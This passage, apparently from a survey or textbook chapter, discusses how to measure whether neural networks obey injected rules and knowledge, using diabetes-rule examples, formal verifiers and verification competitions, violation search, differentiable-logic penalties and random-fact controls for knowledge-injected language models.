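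Raising a₁ improves both scores, while raising a₀ improves adherence but lowers accuracy. The baseline network's adherence must be split in the same way. If injection raises overall adherence from 80% to 90%, comparing the two splits shows whether the network has stopped making errors that the rule could have prevented or has started applying the rule to real exceptions. Magnini does not split the diabetes results this way, so we cannot tell how much of the 5.4-point gain in adherence was medically right.

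The split does not show whether a high a₀ is good or bad, because a rule and a label can disagree for several reasons. If the label is a recording error, the network should follow the rule, and the apparent loss of accuracy is an artefact of the test data. If the patient is a real exception to the rule, the network should follow the label. If the rule expresses a legal or safety requirement, the network has to obey it even where past decisions did not. Someone who knows the subject therefore has to examine at least a sample of the disagreements.

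### Why no score covers all three families

None of these scores works for every kind of injected knowledge. Loesch and colleagues reviewed 63 neurosymbolic systems that use ontologies or knowledge graphs, and none of the ten most common measures checks whether the output respects the knowledge. About seven rare measures do, including a constraint satisfaction rate and a subsumption violation rate, but most of the rare measures appear in only one paper each. Many of the standard graphs also contain few explicit constraints to check the output against.

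Adherence is hardest to measure for knowledge embedding, because it is not obvious which predictions would violate a fact in a graph. "Metformin treats type 2 diabetes" does not determine what a network should predict about a patient's risk of complications. An evaluator would first have to add a rule that connects the fact to the output, such as that two patients who differ only in taking equivalent drugs should get similar predictions. The score would then depend on this rule as much as on the graph.

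Rules also differ in importance and reliability. A count of violations gives the same weight to labelling a motorbike as a bus and labelling a red light as green, although only the second could send a car into a junction. In *ROAD-R*, an average over rules would mostly reflect the 214 forbidden pairs. Weighting the rules could correct for this, but two research groups could choose different weights and get different results from the same predictions. Some rules, such as the rule that papers cite others on the same topic, are meant to hold only most of the time, so 100% compliance is the wrong target for them.

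Other constraints apply to groups. Suppose a fairness rule requires a network to approve loans for men and women at the same rate, and the network approves 60 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women. The network breaks the rule by 10 percentage points, but no individual decision breaks it, so there is no v to count or n to divide by. The natural score is the gap between the two rates, which cannot be meaningfully averaged with adherence.

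Researchers can compare networks from different families if the knowledge directly constrains the output, as a class hierarchy does. For example, they can count how often each network breaks the hierarchy by predicting type 2 diabetes without predicting diabetes. This count covers only the cases in the test set, unlike a formal proof, which covers all inputs.

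## Does obedience on test data hold for new inputs, and did the injection cause it?

Adherence is the share of applicable cases in which a network's prediction follows a rule. A network with perfect adherence on a test set of patients can still break the rule for the next patient. It might also have followed the rule without any injection, because it could have learned the rule from the training data alone. Checking whether the rule holds for untested inputs requires a proof or a deliberate search for violations. Checking whether the injection caused the adherence requires comparing the network with others that were given no knowledge or different knowledge.

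### A proof for a single neuron

Suppose a model computes the score

s = 0.05 × (glucose − 125) + 0.1 × (BMI − 30) − 0.2

and returns "diabetic" when s is positive. The test set contains 100 patients who meet the conditions of the first diabetes rule, and all of them are well above both thresholds. The model calls every one of them diabetic, so its adherence is 100%. But a patient with a glucose of 126 and a BMI of 31 gets a score of 0.05 + 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.05. The rule applies, and the model returns "not diabetic".

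One can find this fault without any patient data by finding the lowest score in the region where the rule applies. Both weights are positive, so the score is lowest at the corner where both readings are lowest, with glucose at 125 and BMI at 30. The score there is −0.2, and the model breaks the rule throughout a small triangle that extends from that corner to a glucose of 129 along one side and a BMI of 32 along the other.

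If the constant were +0.01 instead of −0.2, the minimum would be 0.01, and the same argument would prove that the model obeys the rule for every possible patient. The original model already obeys the second diabetes rule for all inputs, since its score never exceeds −1.95 when glucose is at most 100 and BMI is at most 25.

Testing gives much weaker assurance. If the model broke the rule for 3% of the patients it applies to, a random sample of 100 such patients would contain no violations about 5% of the time. Finding no violations in 100 patients therefore leaves violation rates of up to about 3% plausible, and that bound applies only to patients from the same population.

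### Bounding the output of a network

A network's lowest score may not be at a corner, because its neurons make the function nonlinear between the corners. Programs called verifiers look for a bound on the score instead. Many networks use the ReLU activation function, max(0, z), which makes the arithmetic simple.

A tiny example network has one input, x, which is a glucose reading rescaled so that 125 becomes 0 and 225 becomes 1. It has two neurons, max(0, x) and max(0, x − 0.4), and it computes its score by subtracting the second from the first and then adding 0.2. A verifier has to show that the score is positive for every x from 0 to 1.

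The simplest method passes ranges through the network. The first neuron lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.6, so the score is at least 0 − 0.6 + 0.2 = −0.4. This bound is too low to prove the rule, because it combines the lowest value of one neuron with the highest value of the other, and no single x produces both. Here, branch and bound splits the range of x in two and bounds the score on each half, which does prove the rule. For x up to 0.5, the second neuron is at most 0.1, so the score is at least 0.1. For x above 0.5, the first neuron is at least 0.5, so the score is again at least 0.1.

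Sloping bounds often make splitting unnecessary. The second neuron never exceeds 0.6x on this range, so the score is at least x − 0.6x + 0.2 = 0.2 + 0.4x, which is never below 0.2.

A constraint solver instead searches for an x that breaks the rule, treating each bend as two cases. If x is at most 0.4, the score is x + 0.2, which can't be zero or less in this range. If x is above 0.4, the score is always 0.6. Neither case contains a violation, so the rule holds. With n bends there can be 2ⁿ cases, so a practical solver has to rule out large groups of them at once.

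Both methods work on the finished network, so they apply whether a penalty or a module injected the rule. The minimum and maximum operations in a KINS module are piecewise linear, so a verifier can handle them like ReLU.

### What verifiers can handle

An annual competition tests how many problems these methods can settle. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven tools on 25 sets of problems, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranked 13 tools on 30 sets. α,β-CROWN, which combines sloping bounds with branch and bound, won both times. In 2026 it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182.

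Some of these problems closely resemble the diabetes rules. One set has networks that predict how much longer an aircraft part will last, and some of its rules require the prediction to stay within a given range whenever the sensor readings are within certain limits. These networks have up to 262,000 parameters. Another set uses ACAS Xu, a group of small networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions, each with five inputs and about 13,000 parameters. When researchers first verified the ACAS Xu networks in 2017, checking a single rule could take days, while the 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds.

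The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, but some of the rules for it allow only one pixel of an image to change. The networks in the vision transformer set, which belong to the same family as today's language models, have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. Another set that includes transformers has networks with up to 68 million parameters, but these take only five inputs. Even on image classifiers trained to be easy to verify, α,β-CROWN did not finish 5% of 60,000 problems within the limit of 1,000 seconds each.

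A verifier can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, although the winner did so only once. Most verifiers also treat arithmetic as exact, but computers round numbers, so a score very close to zero can change sign when the network runs. One long-term goal, according to Ladner and colleagues, is to have proofs that another program could check.

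A counterexample also needs interpretation, because it may describe an impossible patient. The region "glucose at least 125 and BMI at least 30" places no limits on the other inputs, so a verifier may return an input describing a two-year-old with ten pregnancies. The designer can add conditions to exclude such cases, but a proof then covers only inputs that meet those conditions.

Some rules relate several predictions to each other. Papi (2026), in *Integrating and Reasoning with Data-Induced Information*, considers separate classifiers for "pregnant" and "male" and a rule that nobody is both. Papi shows that checking whether any possible patient would get both labels is an NP-complete problem, so no known method is fast in every case. In preliminary tests, the neural-network verifier Marabou was much faster than general-purpose solvers. For class hierarchies, a fixed final layer that takes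 the maximum over subclasses avoids the problem, whatever the size of the network underneath. Everything after that layer still has to be checked, because unequal cut-offs can break the hierarchy. If "diabetes" has a cut-off of 0.6 and "type 2 diabetes" one of 0.5, a patient who scores 0.55 on both gets the label "type 2 diabetes" without "diabetes".

### Rules about images and text

A verifier can start from a glucose threshold but not from the rule "if there is a pedestrian, stop", because nobody can write "the picture shows a pedestrian" as a range for each pixel. Most researchers instead verify a weaker statement, that the answer stays correct when every pixel of a given test image changes by a small amount. The proof then covers only small changes to that image, not other images of pedestrians. *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* notes that most rules in the literature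 are of this weaker kind.

A generative model can describe a more meaningful region. In one set of competition problems, the model takes a handwritten digit and a few numbers that control its slant. The verifier treats the generator and the classifier as one network and checks a range of slants. In another set, a generator draws the road ahead of a car from the distance to an obstacle and four numbers that describe the surroundings. Either proof applies only to images the generator can draw, and real photographs may differ from them.

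For text, the competition's safeNLP problems convert sentences into vectors of 30 numbers. Each problem draws the smallest box around the vectors of one sentence and its paraphrases, and the task is to check whether a small network classifies every point in the box correctly. But the space around a sentence's vector may contain no other valid sentence, as Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025) point out in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*. A proof can therefore cover many points that no text produces and still miss a new paraphrase whose vector falls outside the box.

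### Searching for violations

A search that follows the slope of the violation, as in training on altered images, takes less computation than a proof. If a step leads outside the region where the rule applies, the program moves the point back to the edge. For the single-neuron model, the search would lower glucose and BMI step by step until it reached the corner at 125 and 30. In a network, it can stop at a local peak or on a flat stretch, so researchers repeat it from many starting points.

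The same 2025 paper tested a small network that steers a gliding drone towards a straight line. Each rule applied to a range of positions and speeds. The table shows how often the network obeyed at random points and at the worst points a search could find, with and without a DL2 penalty in training:

| Rule | No penalty, random | No penalty, search | DL2, random | DL2, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
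| Far above the line: pitch down | 96.9% | 34.4% | 100% | 98.4% |
| Close to the line at a suitable angle: steer moderately | 23.4% | 0% | 100% | 95.3% |
| Just above the line and diving fast: pitch up | 0% | 0% | 100% | 95.3% |
| Close to the line: react smoothly to small changes | 57.8% | 0% | 100% | 71.9% |

The first row shows that ordinary test points can be misleading. On those points, the network trained without a penalty appears to have nearly learned the rule from data, yet the search found a violation in about two thirds of the regions. Adding the penalty raised the typical steering error from 3% of the output's range to between 5.5% and 15%, depending on the rule. The violation percentages are all multiples of 1/64, so the test apparently used only 64 starting points.

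Failing to find a counterexample does not prove that none exists. The competition includes a set of problems, SoundnessBench, with counterexamples deliberately placed where the usual search is unlikely to find them.

### Do penalties make rules provable?

Slusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2022) observe in *Differentiable Logics for Neural Network Training and Verification* that ordinary networks rarely satisfy the rules people want to verify. Training first with a penalty for breaking those rules should therefore allow a verifier to prove more. *Vehicle* is a programming language for combining training and verification in this way. According to *Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation* (2024), a designer writes a rule once, and Vehicle translates it into both a training loss and a query for a verifier. This avoids the risk of training on one version of a rule and verifying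 another.

The 2026 experiments with the logic QLL provide the most direct evidence. Flinkow and colleagues used Vehicle and Marabou to verify networks that classify pictures of clothes and shoes. The rule was that no small change to a picture of clothing may make any kind of footwear score higher than the correct answer, and vice versa.

| Training | Accuracy | Search finds no violation | Rule proved | Undecided after 30 seconds |
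|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 87.4% | 35.8% | 19.0% | 1.8% |
| DL2 | 86.9% | 99.8% | 31.0% | 36.6% |
| STL | 87.2% | 99.8% | 25.8% | 35.0% |
| QLL | 85.2% | 99.0% | 87.2% | 12.0% |

For DL2, Marabou found violations close to about 32% of the pictures, while the search had found them close to only 0.2%. The three penalties look equally good when judged by the search alone. DL2's penalty is flat where the rule holds, which leaves the search no slope to follow, but this can't fully explain the gap between the two methods, because STL's penalty doesn't go flat in this way and its gap is just as large.

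The penalties also helped with a rule that the correct digit must score above a fixed threshold. Marabou proved this rule for 2.0% of images without a penalty, 24.2% with DL2 and 93.4% with STL or QLL. But DL2 did not help on the dice pictures. So a penalty can make a rule much easier to prove, but how much it helps depends heavily on the formula and the rule.

These figures don't isolate the effect of the logic, because only the networks with penalties trained on the altered images that the search had found. A fairer control would be a network trained on altered images with the ordinary loss.

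Verification can also guide repairs. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) applies it to decision trees rather than neural networks. The trees predict lateral spreading, a sideways movement of the ground in earthquakes. Building in the constraint that the output may only rise with a given input fixed the model's violation of one of four specifications, but verification showed that it still violated the other three, which involved thresholds and combinations of conditions.

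### When the population changes

A network's adherence can fall at a new hospital even if the network hasn't changed. Suppose it follows the first diabetes rule for every applicable patient with a glucose above 140, but for only 60% of those between 125 and 140. If 10% of the applicable patients are in the lower range, adherence is 96%. At a screening clinic where half of them are, it is 80%. Reporting adherence separately for each range lets readers estimate it elsewhere, as long as the network behaves similarly within each range.

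The baseline comparison also has to use the new population, because both networks may obey the rule in clear cases. The injection would then make a difference only at the clinic with many borderline patients.

A proof over the whole region holds for any mix of patients, but it doesn't protect against measurement errors. If the clinic's glucose meter reads 10% too low, a patient with a true glucose of 130 enters the network as 117, and the rule no longer applies to the recorded number. A proof also doesn't show that the rule is medically right for the new population.

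### Networks with no rule or the wrong rule

In the drone experiment, even a comparison with the simplest control, the same network without the injected knowledge, depends on which inputs are tested. The penalty raised obedience to the first drone rule by 3 percentage points on random inputs and by 64 percentage points on the worst inputs the search could find.

Comparison with a plain baseline also doesn't show whether the rule's content mattered, because injection can add neurons, training time or a general push towards one answer. In Magnini's diabetes experiment, the injected network followed the first rule more often, but it also called more patients diabetic overall. A useful control would apply a penalty with the same conclusion, "diabetic", to an equally large group of randomly chosen patients. If adherence to the real rule rose from 80% to 89% with the random penalty and to 90% with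 the real one, the rule's content would account for only one of the ten points.

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks*, ran this kind of control on language models that receive facts from a knowledge graph. Fu and colleagues replaced the facts that match the names in a text with randomly chosen ones, or with random numbers, during both fine-tuning (training for a particular task) and testing. They used five models and 12 datasets. The table shows some of their F1 scores (%), with published figures for the models without injection:

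| Model and task | No injection | Matching facts | Random facts | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-BERT, medical terms | 92.5 | 94.0 | 93.9 | 93.8 |
| K-BERT, financial terms | 86.1 | 87.5 | 87.4 | 87.2 |
| ERNIE, types of entity | 73.6 | 75.3 | 75.4 | 75.1 |
| LUKE, questions about a text | 90.9 | 92.3 | 92.4 | 92.3 |
| KeBioLM, names of diseases | 84.7 | 88.0 | 88.6 | – |

Adding the facts gave gains of 1.4 to 3.3 points over the first column, but adding random facts gave almost the same gains. A comparison with the first column alone therefore can't show that the content of the facts caused the improvement. Fu and colleagues suggest that the models treat the added material as noise, which can help in the same way as slightly altered training examples.

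The result is strongest for K-BERT, which receives no graph in its general pre-training. ERNIE, LUKE and KeBioLM had already learned from entities or facts during pre-training, and the random facts did not undo this, so their advantage over the plain models may still come from knowledge. A small effect is also possible in K-BERT. Each figure is an average of five runs, and the variation between runs on the medical terms is compatible with matching facts being up to about half a point better than random ones.

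Relying on published baselines is another weakness. On TACRED, a dataset of relations between people and organisations, ERNIE with matching facts scored 63.8 when Fu and colleagues ran it, below its published 68.0 and plain BERT's 66.0. The comparison between matching and random facts avoids this problem because they ran both themselves.

They then tried simpler knowledge. For a sentence about Grumpy Cat, they added only its name, its type and a broader concept ("Grumpy Cat cat animal"). On FewRel, another dataset of relations, BERT scored 84.9 without injection, 83.4 with random concepts and 87.3 with the right ones, as one would expect if the content matters. On the entity-type task, however, the gap between right and random concepts was only 0.4 points. Most of the experiments used BERT-sized models, so they don't show how today's larger models would behave.

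### Changing one rule or fact

A network that receives random facts throughout training can learn to ignore them. Fu and colleagues' control therefore tests whether the right facts improve the result, but it provides weaker evidence about whether a network trained on the right facts relies on them. To test reliance, a researcher can train a network with correct facts, then change one fact and check whether the predictions change accordingly.

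This is most informative for knowledge embedding, where there is often no rule to verify. With K-BERT, the researcher can edit a fact in the graph at prediction time, for example by making Beijing the capital of Japan. Only the answers that depend on that fact should change. With TransE vectors, the edit requires some retraining. Retraining the whole graph would move every vector, so it is better to refit only the edited drug's vector and freeze the others. The researcher also has to decide beforehand which predictions should change and in which direction, because a change in the output alone could mean that the network reacts to any unfamiliar vector.

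The same test works for penalties, but the network has to be retrained with the changed rule, because a penalty acts only during training. Suppose the designer raises the glucose threshold in the first diabetes rule from 125 to 140. If the rule shaped the predictions, the retrained network should predict "diabetic" less often for patients with a BMI of at least 30 and glucose between the two thresholds, and about as often for those with glucose above 140. Predictions also vary somewhat between training runs with the same rule, so the shift has to exceed that variation over several runs.

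A researcher can test a hard output layer by changing the rule without retraining and confirming that the outputs obey the new version. Counting how often the layer alters an answer shows how much it contributes. In the driving videos of *ROAD-R*, more than 90% of the raw predictions broke a rule, so the correction clearly caused the obedience. If a layer never alters an answer on the test data, the network was already obeying the rule there, and the layer matters only for other inputs.
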